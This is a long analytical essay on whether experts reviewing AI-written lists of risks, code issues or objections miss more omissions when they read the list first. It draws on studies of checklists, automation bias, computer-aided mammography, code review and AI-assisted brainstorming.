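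Explanations that reviewers take from an AI list probably matter more for some kinds of list than for others. A list of risks doesn't usually explain anything away, so a reviewer who reads about fire still has a reason to think about flooding. But when a reviewer reads in an AI list of objections to a scientific paper that a surprising result is due to a small sample, they already have an explanation for the result. They may then never check whether the researchers made a coding error, especially if the objection about sample size is correct.

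### What checklists gain and lose

This seems to conflict with the popularity of checklists, which people deliberately read before or during a search. Auditors have used them to look for signs of fraud, sometimes with poor results. In 1989, Karen Pincus had auditors assess a case with fraud and a case without it, and gave some of them a questionnaire of warning signs. Auditors with the questionnaire considered a fuller and more uniform set of signs. The two groups gave similar assessments of the case without fraud, but auditors without the questionnaire were better at recognising the risk in the case with fraud.

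In a 2004 study, Stephen Asare and Arnold Wright gave 69 auditors a case involving fraud. Auditors who used a standard checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those who had none. Those given a standard programme of audit tests also planned less effective tests than those who had to design their own.

Checklists can still help people find the items they list. In a 2013 experiment by Matthew Sibbald and colleagues, 15 experts interpreted electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). They corrected more mistakes when they verified their interpretations with a checklist than without one. They formed their own view before using the checklist, and the researchers chose this order partly to avoid disrupting the experts' usual approach.

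In *Recall as a self-limiting process*, Roediger (1978) had people study words from several categories, then showed them the names of only some of those categories. They recalled more words from the named categories, and fewer from the rest, than people who saw no names. The drop in recall for the unnamed categories grew as more categories were named, and it wasn't simply due to the delay before people got to them. This also limits the earlier idea of giving reviewers the headings of an AI list. The headings may help reviewers search the areas the list covers but make them less likely to think of an area it leaves out.

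A checklist can improve detection of the items it names while worsening the final judgement. Suppose a company shows 20 warning signs, and an auditor's checklist names 12 of them. Without the checklist, the auditor notices six of those 12 and four of the other eight. With it, the auditor notices ten of the 12 but only one of the other eight. The total rises from ten to 11, which makes the checklist look helpful, but if the sign that reveals a fraud isn't on the checklist, the auditor's chance of noticing it falls from one in two to one in eight.

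The answers may also reassure the auditor. If 30 questions about fraud produce 27 innocent answers, the three worrying ones can look unimportant, even when they would alarm an experienced auditor who had noticed only those three. This could help explain why the auditors with a checklist in Asare and Wright's experiment gave lower ratings, although neither audit experiment isolates the cause.

Reading an AI list first is harder to justify than reading a checklist first. An auditor uses a checklist to know what to look for, so it helps only if the auditor reads it before finishing the search. A valid item on an AI list is already written down and will be in the finished review whether the expert reads it before or after searching. Reading the list first therefore brings no gain like the one from six to ten named signs in the made-up audit. But it can still make the expert miss unlisted points,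 as a checklist can, and those are the only points the expert's search can add to coverage.

### Different causes need different remedies

If the list has interrupted an expert's usual order of thinking, closing it should help, as long as the expert returns to that order instead of continuing from the last item they read. For details the expert has read only once in a project file, rereading the file without the list seems more likely to help than waiting, though nobody appears to have tested this with reviewers.

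Fixation is harder to undo, because closing the list doesn't make the reviewer forget the examples. A break may help a little. In 1991, Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship found that people who had seen misleading words next to a word puzzle were more likely to solve it after a break. A reviewer who has already read the AI list could therefore wait and search on another day. If the reviewer hasn't read it yet, searching first avoids the problem, though some of the time will go to points already on the list.

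Reviewers who stop too soon need a rule that doesn't depend on how complete the list feels. An organiser can set the length of the search in advance and ask reviewers to change approach when they run out of ideas. For example, a reviewer who can't find more risks by going through the project's stages can start again with the people it affects. A fixed length doesn't help a reviewer who thinks of a risk, such as a supplier's bankruptcy, but doesn't write it down. That reviewer should record every possible risk as it comes up and decide only afterwards which ones matter.

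To keep a reviewer from inheriting the model's explanation, the organiser can hold back the model's reasoning and show the reviewer only the observation that needs explaining. For the paper with the surprising result, the reviewer would see the result and write down several possible causes before reading the model's explanation, which is that the sample was small. If the reviewer has already read that explanation, a colleague who hasn't is probably a better choice for this part of the search.

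## What professionals miss when they start from a machine's findings

Before a software team adds new code to a product, a colleague usually reads it and lists the problems. A language model can now draft that list in seconds, so code review closely resembles checking an AI-generated list of considerations. Code review is also easier to study than the review of a list of risks, because researchers can plant problems in the code and count how many each reviewer reports.

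*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied how 29 developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, used AI code reviews. The reviews came from GPT-4, which later models have far surpassed, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much a current AI review leaves out. It still shows how experienced developers used an incomplete review.

### Developers who started from GPT-4's review

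The researchers took six small programs, such as a maze generator and a to-do list, in both Java and Python, and planted 48 issues across the 12 versions. The issues included logic errors, duplicated code and documentation that didn't match the program. Most developers reviewed three programs, each under a different condition. They reviewed one alone. For another, they started from GPT-4's review and could delete, reword or add comments. For the third, they started from a review that contained every planted issue. The researchers had written that review and had GPT-4 rephrase it, but told the developers that a machine had produced it. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each condition.

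| | Working alone | Starting from GPT-4's review | Starting from the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues on the list (mean) | no list | 42% | 100% |
| Planted issues in the finished review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| All issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the list (mean) | no list | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Distinct lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
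| Time (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review had 42% of the planted issues in front of them before they began, yet they finished level with developers who started from nothing. In the formula for coverage, m is 42% and the finished review reaches 50%. If the developers kept every planted issue on the list, their recall on omissions was

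r = (50 − 42) / (100 − 42) = 8 / 58, or about 14%.

Working alone, developers found 50% of the planted issues. If, after reading GPT-4's review, they had found half of the issues it missed, coverage would have been 42% + 58% × 0.5, or 71%. Each program had four planted issues on average, so the difference between 50% and 71% is slightly less than one issue per program.

The 14% is only a rough estimate because it comes from subtracting a mean from a median. If the mean for the finished reviews was 55%, the developers would have found 22% of the planted issues GPT-4 missed. They may also have deleted some planted issues that GPT-4 had listed. They kept 81% of its issues based on the average counts, or 89% by the paper's figure, which is probably an average of the shares kept in individual reviews. If they deleted planted issues at the same rate as others, they must have found between 22% and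 28% of the planted issues GPT-4 missed for the finished reviews to include 50% of all planted issues.

The issues GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too, in which case 71% is too much to expect. Suppose developers working alone found 70% of the issues GPT-4 listed. They must then have found about 36% of the ones it missed, and the expected coverage falls to 63%. But difficulty alone can't easily explain the result. If GPT-4's review had no effect on the search, developers working alone must have found every planted issue it contained and only 14% of the others.

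Tufano and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounted for experience, program and type of issue. The estimated odds of finding a planted issue were nearly identical with and without GPT-4's review. The reported standard error implies a 95% interval from about half the odds to double. Doubling the odds would raise a 50% chance of finding an issue to about 67%, so the hypothetical 71% lies just outside that interval. But the model treats issues from the same review as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

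The longer reviews didn't contain more of the serious problems. Two developers from outside the experiment rated the issues from 1 (minor) to 3 (serious enough to block the code). The planted issues averaged 2.2, the extra issues people found alone 1.8, and GPT-4's extra issues 1.6. The two developers' ratings agreed only weakly after correcting for chance. But in one program, GPT-4 missed that the conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16, while elsewhere it suggested adding explanatory comments to code that was already fairly clear.

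The AI review didn't save time either. Developers with a list took about 15 minutes longer on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even the complete review took time to read and check against the code. Confidence hardly differed between conditions, so asking developers how sure they were would not have revealed which reviews had started from an incomplete list.

### Fewer additions can be misleading

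Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported about 4.7 issues beyond those they kept from it, compared with 7.7 from developers who worked alone. As in the design studies, issues already on the list could not count as additions, so the lower number does not by itself show a narrower search. If GPT-4's review contained 42% of the issues a developer would have reported alone, the same share as it contained of the planted issues, about 4.5 of the 7.7 were left to add. On that assumption, the developers added about as many issues as they would have without any narrowing.

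The count of distinct lines avoids this problem because it includes comments kept from the list as well as new ones. If reviewers given GPT-4's comments had searched as widely as before and kept those comments, together they should have covered at least as many lines as reviewers working alone. They covered 371 lines, compared with 484 for those working alone. The average review covered about the same number of lines in all conditions, so the total fell because different reviewers commented on the same places more often. In one program, three developers working alone raised eight issues at places where neither of the others had commented, while three developers with GPT-4's review raised three.

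This is fairly good evidence that the AI review narrowed the search. But developers could attach a comment to one line or to a whole block, so a few who selected large blocks could have raised the line total considerably. The paper also includes no test of whether the difference between the pooled totals could be due to chance.

The condition with the complete review suggests less narrowing. That review listed only the four planted issues, so it omitted any other problem in the program. Developers who saw it reported about 5.6 unlisted issues (9.6 − 4.0). Developers working alone reported 7.7 issues, of which about two were planted, leaving about 5.7 others. By this estimate, which is as rough as the 14%, the list did not reduce the number of unlisted issues developers found.

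The length of the list may explain the difference, since GPT-4's reviews averaged nearly nine issues. Severity may matter too, because the unplanted issues were mostly less serious and a developer can probably always find another small thing to improve. The result for planted issues deserves more weight because the researchers knew in advance what there was to find. Still, one experiment with 24 reviews per condition can't show that recall on omissions generally falls to 14%, and the researchers warn that the sample may be too small.

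### Students with an automated monitor

The issues omitted in the code experiment may have been harder than the others. An older experiment on automation bias avoids this problem. *Does automation bias decision-making* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared the errors people made on the same events in a simulated flight task, with and without a machine's help. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. The participants were 80 undergraduates, not pilots.

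Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, while watching a map and four gauges for events that required pressing a button. For half the students, an automated monitor announced the events and gave instructions for responding to them. Of the 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the monitor could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges were always right.

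Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. When the monitor gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges or the map contradicted it.

Students with the monitor still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7 for the others. The monitor announced most events, and its help with those outweighed the extra mistakes. Reviewers can add an AI list's valid items to the finished review even if they search first, so this overall advantage isn't a reason to read the list before searching. The groups' results on the six unannounced events are therefore more relevant here.

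The effect is probably larger than it would be in a careful review, because the joystick task needed constant attention and a gauge event disappeared after ten seconds, while a reviewer can reread a document as often as they like. But the students' task was easier in another way, because an unannounced event was still visible on a gauge.

### Cancers that the software didn't mark

In radiology, computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of an X-ray that may be abnormal, and a professional reader then decides whether to call the patient back for more tests. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what happened when the software failed to mark a cancer.

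Their study followed a British trial in which 50 professional readers judged 180 breast-screening cases, both with and without the software. On average, the software made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy patients they called back. But the trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few to show how readers performed when it failed.

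Alberdi and colleagues put together 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The software had correctly marked only ten of the cancers. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the software's marks and called back only 52% of the patients with cancer. This was lower than the researchers had expected, and they wondered whether the cases were simply difficult. They gave the same cases, without the marks, to 19 other readers, who called back 68%.

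| What the software did | Cancers | Called back, with the marks | Called back, without the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Some of the cancers were probably impossible to see on the X-rays. With the six most doubtful ones excluded, readers called back 33% of the patients whose cancers the software hadn't marked at all when they used the software, and 54% when they didn't.

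The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the groups may have differed in how readily they called anyone back. The readers with the software also called back fewer patients whose cancers it had marked correctly, by nine percentage points, and slightly fewer healthy patients, though neither difference was statistically significant. A correct mark seems unlikely to have made a cancer harder to find, so the nine-point gap may reflect a difference between the groups. If so, subtracting it would reduce the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers to about 16 points. But lower qualifications don't explain the worse result, because 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it.

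Readers in the software group were told to examine the films as usual before looking at the marks, but they recorded their findings on printouts that already showed the marks. An organiser who tells an expert to "think first, then read the list" but gives them one document for both steps is relying on much the same instruction.

The readers also seem not to have noticed how much worse the software had become. It had missed about 30% of the cancers in the earlier trial and missed two-thirds in the new cases. Only ten readers answered the questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the proportion of missed cancers had stayed the same, and five found the marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones. A reviewer who has checked many good AI lists in one field could likewise fail to notice that the model is much weaker in another.

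It can be sensible to treat a missing mark as a sign that a patient is healthy, as Alberdi and colleagues acknowledge. An earlier evaluation found that the software marked about 90% of cancers, and it placed about two marks on an average case, so a film with no marks probably did deserve less suspicion. But relying on missing marks is a bad habit in someone whose job is to catch the software's misses. If an expert assumes that an unlisted risk can't be serious because the model would have listed it, the organiser gains little from having the expert search.

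### Where people look and what they dismiss

A reader could miss an unmarked cancer by never looking at it, or by seeing it and judging it harmless. *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search* (Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012) is one of the few attempts to track the eyes of people using software that marks areas of an image. In its two laboratory studies, 47 people without radiology training searched images less completely when the software marked some areas. They spent much more time on the marked areas and less on the rest, according to *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* (Ridley, 2012). They found more of the marked targets and fewer of the unmarked ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

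An average can hide a change like this, as the total did in the earlier checklist example. This may have happened in the British screening trial, where the averages also stayed the same.

People also dismiss things they have seen. In one of the experiments in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump when the software had marked the wrong place. This didn't happen in all of the laboratory's experiments. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that some of their readers also dismissed abnormalities they had noticed, because the software hadn't marked them.

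The results on dismissal are probably more relevant to AI lists than those on eye movements. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) points out that a mark drawn on an image captures attention by itself and can cover part of the tissue. A list of risks doesn't physically cover anything, but a reviewer can still think of a risk, see that it isn't listed and decide it isn't worth mentioning.

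### Whether distrust helps

Reviewers may rely too much on a machine even when they know it makes mistakes. Skitka's students missed many of the events that their monitor didn't announce, although they already somewhat distrusted it. On average they believed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Their distrust evidently didn't make them watch the gauges closely enough.

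*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection* offers slightly more support for warnings. In one of its experiments, a strong warning about the software's errors reduced the number of missed cancers, though people still relied on the software too much in every experiment. This is more encouraging than the earlier fault-tree results, perhaps because someone who has been warned can look again at the unmarked tissue on an X-ray, where a missed cancer may be visible.

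In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. Certain passages were labelled as generated by a language model, but people had written all of the code. The same passages appeared with a label for some participants and without one for others.

Practitioners spent longer looking at a passage when it had the label, up to 60% longer for the more complex code. But the distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, didn't change. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers deliberately did not score whether anyone found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time was useful. The study also concerns AI as the author of code rather than as its reviewer. If reviewers of an AI list react similarly,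 they may spend the extra time checking the listed items, which would help them catch false items but not omissions.

### One comment from a colleague

The best evidence against a narrowing effect also comes from code review. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders*, asked 85 developers to find as many bugs as possible in a short piece of Java code. Each version of the code contained two bugs of one kind and one of another. Half the developers, chosen at random, saw a comment from an earlier reviewer that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers counted how many developers found the other similar bug and how many found the unrelated one.

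In one version, the comment was about a missing check for an empty value, which developers often don't look for. In the other, it was about an unusual input that made the program return the wrong result, a kind of bug developers usually do look for.

| Subject of the comment | Found the similar bug, with the comment | Found the similar bug, without it | Found the unrelated bug, with the comment | Found the unrelated bug, without it |
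|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check for an empty value | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Unusual input | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

Reviewers who saw the comment about the empty value found the similar bug much more often. Neither comment reduced the share of reviewers who found the unrelated bug by a statistically significant amount. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments remind reviewers of problems they would otherwise overlook and don't distract them from others. They see no reason to hide earlier comments from later reviewers.

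The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion much better than the second. In both versions, developers who saw a comment found the unrelated bug less often. Overall, 63% of them found it, compared with 71% of the others. The groups were small, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 28 percentage points to a rise of about 11. A fall from 50% to 14% therefore looks unlikely, but a fall from 50% to 25% is compatible with the data. The researchers argue that a larger sample would at most have revealed a trivial effect, but the difference in the first version was 16 points, which would matter to anyone who needed the unrelated bug found.

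A single comment also differs from a finished AI list. A developer who reads one remark from a colleague has no reason to think the colleague has checked the whole program, whereas GPT-4's reviews looked complete. One comment also leaves far more for the developer to discover. Spadini and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a longer list doing harm, and it fits the rough estimate that a list of four issues did little harm in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. An experiment could test how the effect changes as a list grows by showing reviewers one, four or nine valid comments on the same program.

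Both experiments scored reviewers on finding problems in code they could inspect, so the results are weaker evidence about risks that reviewers have to think of themselves.

### Referees who see an AI review

Scientific journals and conferences have to decide whether referees should see an AI review of a paper before writing their own. Spadini and colleagues note that referees normally judge a paper separately, at least at first, so that they don't lead one another into the same mistakes. Giving them all the same AI review at the start removes some of that independence, even if they never read one another's comments.

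The loss might be larger than in code review because AI and human referees often raise different objections. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, one AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human reviewer's points. If a referee would normally raise 11 valid objections, the AI review might contain three of them and lack the other eight. If the AI review reduced recall on omissions as sharply as the 14% estimate implies, from 50% to 14%, the referee would still raise about two of those eight. If recall fell only to 25%, the referee would raise four. The editor would receive all three shared objections in either case.

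These figures only illustrate the possible loss, because they come from applying a result about small programs to scientific papers. Kim and colleagues compared reviews that people and models had written separately, so their data don't cover what referees do after reading an AI review. To measure that, a trial would have to randomly assign referees to see the AI review first or to work without it. Assessors who didn't know which group a referee was in would then judge the objections and count the valid ones that the AI review lacked. A trial that recorded only the length of the reviews, or how helpful authors found them, could miss the loss. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study wrote longer reviews and reported more issues when they started from GPT-4's list, but they didn't find more of the planted issues.

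If each paper has several referees, the trial should also pool their objections before counting them. The average code review covered about as many lines with GPT-4's list as without it, and the narrowing appeared only when the researchers pooled the reviews. An editor who compared referees one at a time might find each review as broad as before and miss that together they covered less of the paper.

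## When an AI-written list helps reviewers find more

An expert who searches without seeing the AI list spends much of the time on points the model has already found. Suppose the expert finds 20 considerations in three hours, and 14 of them are on the list. At nine minutes each, the expert spent about two hours on points that the finished review would have contained anyway. If reading the list first takes an hour, an expert can spend the remaining two hours looking for omissions. That is enough time to find the same six omissions at 20 minutes each, and more if each takes less time.

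The time saved is useful only if the expert uses it to explore new areas instead of adding variations on the listed points, as people tend to do when they are fixated. Several recent studies suggest that AI suggestions can help people consider a wider range of ideas, although most of these studies didn't ask anyone to review a finished list.

### Hints for teams that get stuck

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops in which 54 people assessed the likely impacts of an AI product. Six teams worked on a companion chatbot and four on a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. Half the teams working on each product had an AI tool built on GPT-4.1. Every team, with or without the tool, listed benefits, risks and ways to reduce the risks.

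| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

With AI, the total number of items was 48% higher for the chatbot and 41% higher for the kidney system. (The paper's text gives the kidney system's increase as 22%, which doesn't match these counts.) But the number of risks rose by only 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system. Of the 40 extra items for the kidney system, 30 were mitigations and four were risks. So an organiser who wants a fuller list of risks can expect a much smaller gain than the increase in total items.

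Five raters with jobs in law or AI engineering scored each item. For the chatbot, they gave the AI-assisted teams higher scores on six of eight measures, including how plausible and how severe the risks were, and about the same scores on uniqueness and novelty. For the kidney system, the raters judged the AI-assisted teams' risks more specific to the product and their mitigations more effective, but most other scores hardly differed. Neither the teams nor the raters had to know anything about transplants, so the workshops can't show what kidney specialists would have gained. Since only three chatbot teams had the tool, one unusually productive team could account for much of the increase.

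The AI-assisted teams wrote their own ideas on a shared board instead of starting from a finished list. When someone asked for hints, the tool based them on what was on the board. The model was therefore used to find gaps in a human list, whereas someone reviewing an AI-written list has to find what the AI missed. Most teams asked for help when they had run out of ideas or time, and one participant said nobody wanted to use the tool until the team had come up with its own ideas.

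Fewer than a quarter of the ideas from teams with the chatbot came directly from the AI. If the share was exactly a quarter, people in those teams produced about 182 ideas themselves, more than the 163 from teams without AI. For risks alone, the same share would mean they produced 72 themselves, compared with 80 from teams without AI. The hints may well have prompted people to think of more benefits and mitigations, but these figures don't show that people thought of more risks themselves.

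An earlier version of the tool posted its own ideas every five to seven minutes. People who tried it found the interruptions intrusive, and one called them patronising. Govers and colleagues conclude that AI works better when people ask for it, which seems plausible, but they didn't directly compare the two versions. Their experiment supports giving AI help to people who have already started searching, but it doesn't test what happens when people read an AI list first.

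### Teams that read an AI list first

Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing that. They gave 11 teams of young chatbot users a report on the risks of a companion chatbot, then asked them to brainstorm risks of their own. Six teams' reports listed risks written by a network of AI agents playing different stakeholders, such as a parent or a policy maker. The other five teams' reports listed the same number of risks from workshops of AI practitioners.

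All the teams brainstormed using the Futures Wheel, a method in which people list a product's direct consequences, then the consequences of those, and so on for three rounds. Teams with the AI report listed an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for teams with the practitioners' report. Both groups averaged 5.2 in the first round, but teams with the AI report listed more in the second (8.7 against 5.2) and third (7.2 against 5.2), which require people to think further ahead.

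This suggests that reading an AI list doesn't have to narrow a search more than reading a human list does. But every team read a list, so the experiment can't show whether the teams would have found more or fewer risks without one. The totals also don't separate new risks from those that restated something in the report. With only 11 teams, chance may also have contributed to the difference.

Teams with the AI report also listed more social, economic and environmental risks (5.6 against 2.4) and slightly fewer privacy and security risks (1.0 against 1.5). Zhou and colleagues think the practitioners' list anchored people on familiar risks, while the AI list encouraged them to explore. But both lists may have anchored their readers, with the AI list directing them to less familiar topics. An organiser might still welcome that, but it wouldn't help reviewers find a kind of risk that the AI list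 lacks.

### Ideas that lead to other ideas

Psychologists call it cognitive stimulation when someone else's idea makes a person think of one they wouldn't have reached alone. In 2000, Karen Dugosh, Paul Paulus and colleagues had people brainstorm while listening to a recording of other people's ideas. Listeners could come up with more ideas than people without a recording, depending on how closely they listened and how many ideas the recording contained.

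The variety of the ideas also matters. In a 2002 study by Bernard Nijstad, Wolfgang Stroebe and Hein Lodewijkx, people shown ideas from many categories covered more categories themselves, while people shown ideas from only a few explored those few in more depth. An AI list of 28 risks across 15 subjects should therefore prompt a wider search than a list of 28 risks about privacy and security.

A listed item can give a reviewer a starting point for working out a new risk. For example, a reviewer of a hospital's new booking system may read that patients could miss a text message, and then realise that the system has no way to reach patients without a phone. The memory experiments, in which a partial list made people recall fewer of the remaining words, seem to contradict the finding that a list can help, but they tested only memory.

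AI suggestions can have a similar effect on variety. In 2025, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues reported an experiment in which more than 800 people thought of unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing example ideas. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, people's ideas became more varied as a group, but the individual ideas were no more creative. With the AI image generator, by contrast, people's ideas became less varied. However, it is easier to think of varied uses for a brick than varied risks, because risks also have to be valid.

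### What AI lists and people leave out

A list can help reviewers find omissions only if they know roughly what it tends to omit. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared the risks identified by AI agents with those identified by 42 experts and 42 laypeople for four products: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app for people considering assisted dying. Both the agents and the people used the Futures Wheel. Some people worked alone, while others could ask an AI for suggestions.

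The agents produced between 27 and 47 distinct risks per product, compared with 7 to 17 from experts without AI and 14 to 20 from laypeople without AI. When people could ask the AI for suggestions, the experts' total rose to between 23 and 32, even though fewer experts worked with AI than without it. The laypeople's total hardly changed (13 to 23). These totals include suggestions that people took from the AI, so they don't show how many more risks the experts thought of themselves.

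Separate panels of experts, who did not know where the risks came from, rated the laypeople's risks as less novel than the agents' but more likely and more severe. The agents tended to describe the failure of whole institutions, such as courts overwhelmed by lawsuits over griefbots, while laypeople described harm to individuals. Laypeople raised no political or economic risks, and the agents raised few political ones except for the assisted-dying app.

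Fröhling and colleagues also interviewed seven leaders in relevant fields, who read 85 of the agents' risks for the toy, the griefbot and the assisted-dying app. The leaders described the agents' list as comprehensive, and one had never thought about some of the risks in that way. Several said the list meant they didn't have to start from a blank page. The leaders then added 19 risks. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them and the message never reached a school or the police. Another thought the assisted-dying app could create a grey market in medicines.

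If all 19 additions were valid, the agents' list contained at most 82% of the valid risks (85 of 104). The true share was probably lower, because the leaders rejected some of the 85 and are unlikely to have found every omission. The leaders added fewer than three risks each, in sessions of 45 to 90 minutes that also included other tasks. No comparable leaders searched without the list, so we can't tell whether the list helped or hindered them.

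Govers and colleagues noticed almost the reverse pattern in their workshops, where the risks people raised were more about society and the long term, while the AI's were mostly about what the model itself could do wrong. The models' instructions may explain the difference. Fröhling's agents had to trace consequences through three rounds until they reached effects on society, whereas the workshop tool gave short hints based on a standard set of risk categories. People also worked alone in one study and in teams in the other.

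Changing the prompt can change what an AI-written list omits, so an organiser can't rely on a general rule such as "AI finds the technical risks and people find the social ones". A reviewer who follows the wrong rule will spend time on areas the list already covers. Advice to reviewers about the list's likely gaps has to come from earlier lists that the same model wrote with similar instructions.

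### Practitioners who wanted to think first

The case for AI suggestions is especially good when reviewers know little about the subject. In *PRIVY* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people who develop AI products, none of them privacy experts, assessed the privacy risks of either an AI meeting assistant or a social media feature. Twelve used a tool with suggestions from GPT-4.1, and the other twelve used a worksheet with the same steps but no AI. Each person chose three risks and planned how to reduce them.

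Thirteen privacy experts then rated the assessments without knowing which tool had produced them. On a six-point scale, the risks identified by people with AI suggestions averaged 5.1 for relevance and 5.5 for severity, compared with 4.1 and 4.5 for those identified without them. The plans for reducing the risks were also better. One participant said they could recognise a surveillance risk when they saw it but wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

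The experiment didn't measure coverage, because everyone had to list exactly three risks. Someone could get excellent ratings by choosing the three best suggestions and overlooking everything else. Both groups also started with a list of 12 types of privacy risk, so the AI only added a product-specific example of each type. That probably helps a product developer more than a privacy expert, who can already think of examples.

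Even so, some participants tried to limit the AI's influence on their thinking. One wrote down ideas before looking at the AI's prompts to avoid being biased by them. Another stopped to check that the assessment included the risks they had thought most important before they saw the suggestions. A third worried that less experienced people would just accept whatever looked good. Participants also proposed that the tool withhold its prompts until users had written their own ideas, or offer fewer suggestions at once.

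Lee and colleagues didn't test these proposals, but the participants' caution resembles what happened in the workshops, where teams also preferred to start with their own ideas. People who start this way may get some of the benefit of AI suggestions while still doing most of the searching themselves, so results from them may not apply to a reviewer who starts with a finished list.

### Research directions

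A list of research directions is harder to judge than a list of risks, because even an expert may not know whether an idea works until someone tries it. In a 2025 study, Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang randomly assigned ideas, some from a language model and others from experts, to 43 researchers in language technology, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying them out. Reviewers scored the ideas before this work and the finished projects after it. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas.

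An AI list of research directions may look more complete than it is, because some items seem valid at first but fail when researchers try them. If eight of 28 promising directions fail this way, the list contains 20 valid considerations. The researchers weren't asked to think of further directions, so the study can't show whether reading the AI's ideas stimulated their own search or narrowed it.

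### What changes as models improve

Most of these studies used models that are now more than a year old, and a better model should leave fewer omissions. The coverage lost when a list narrows the search is

(1 − m) × (r without the list − r with the list).

The table applies this to the rough estimates from the code-review experiment, in which recall on omissions fell from 50% to 14%.

| Considerations on the AI list (m) | Omissions per 100 considerations | Found without seeing the list (r = 50%) | Found after reading the list (r = 14%) | Coverage lost |
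|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 58 | 29 | 8.1 | 20.9 points |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 4.2 | 10.8 points |
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 1.4 | 3.6 points |

If the AI-written list covers 90% of a project's 40 valid considerations, the loss is one or two of them. An organiser could reasonably decide that avoiding this loss isn't worth several hours of an expert's time. The loss may be smaller in practice, because the considerations that a very good model misses are probably hard for people to find too. If experts who hadn't seen the list found only 20% of those missed considerations, and experts who had seen it found 6%, the loss would be 1.4 percentage points.

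The calculation counts all considerations equally, but the last few omissions could be the most serious. For the loss at 90% to matter as much as the loss at 42%, the remaining omissions would have to be nearly six times as serious on average (58 ÷ 10 = 5.8). That would be surprising if models left out points at random or tended to mention the worst risks first (for example, a model asked about a chemical plant will almost certainly mention explosions).

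Some evidence points the other way. Experts in the study by Fröhling and colleagues rated the risks that people identified as more severe than those the agents identified, though the agents may also have listed many of the people's risks. In the code-review experiment, GPT-4 missed more than half of the planted issues, and the extra issues it raised were on average less serious than the planted ones. Neither study measured the severity of what a nearly complete list omits.

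An AI-written list can omit very serious problems when the model wasn't given the relevant facts, and improving the model doesn't fix this. If only the maintenance team knows that a hospital's backup generator failed its last two tests, a model might list "power failure" as a general risk, but it can't identify that this hospital is likely to lose power to its operating theatres. An organiser with a strong model could therefore ask the expert to concentrate on what people at the site know and the model wasn't given.

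### When omissions become rare

Better lists could also make reviewers worse at finding the omissions that remain. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among radiologists, who missed 12% of cancers in a set where half the cases had cancer, and 30% when the same cases were mixed into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare.

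People who rarely find anything tend to give up sooner and to need more convincing before they report something. A reviewer who reads excellent AI lists every week may find no omissions in several of them, and then search the next one only briefly. At m = 90% and r = 50%, an expert who hasn't seen the list might find 20 of a project's 40 considerations and learn only afterwards that just two were new. These regular finds may keep the expert searching, so the gap in r between the two ways of working could widen as models get better. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI lists, and the image experiments used targets that people could see rather than points they had to think of.

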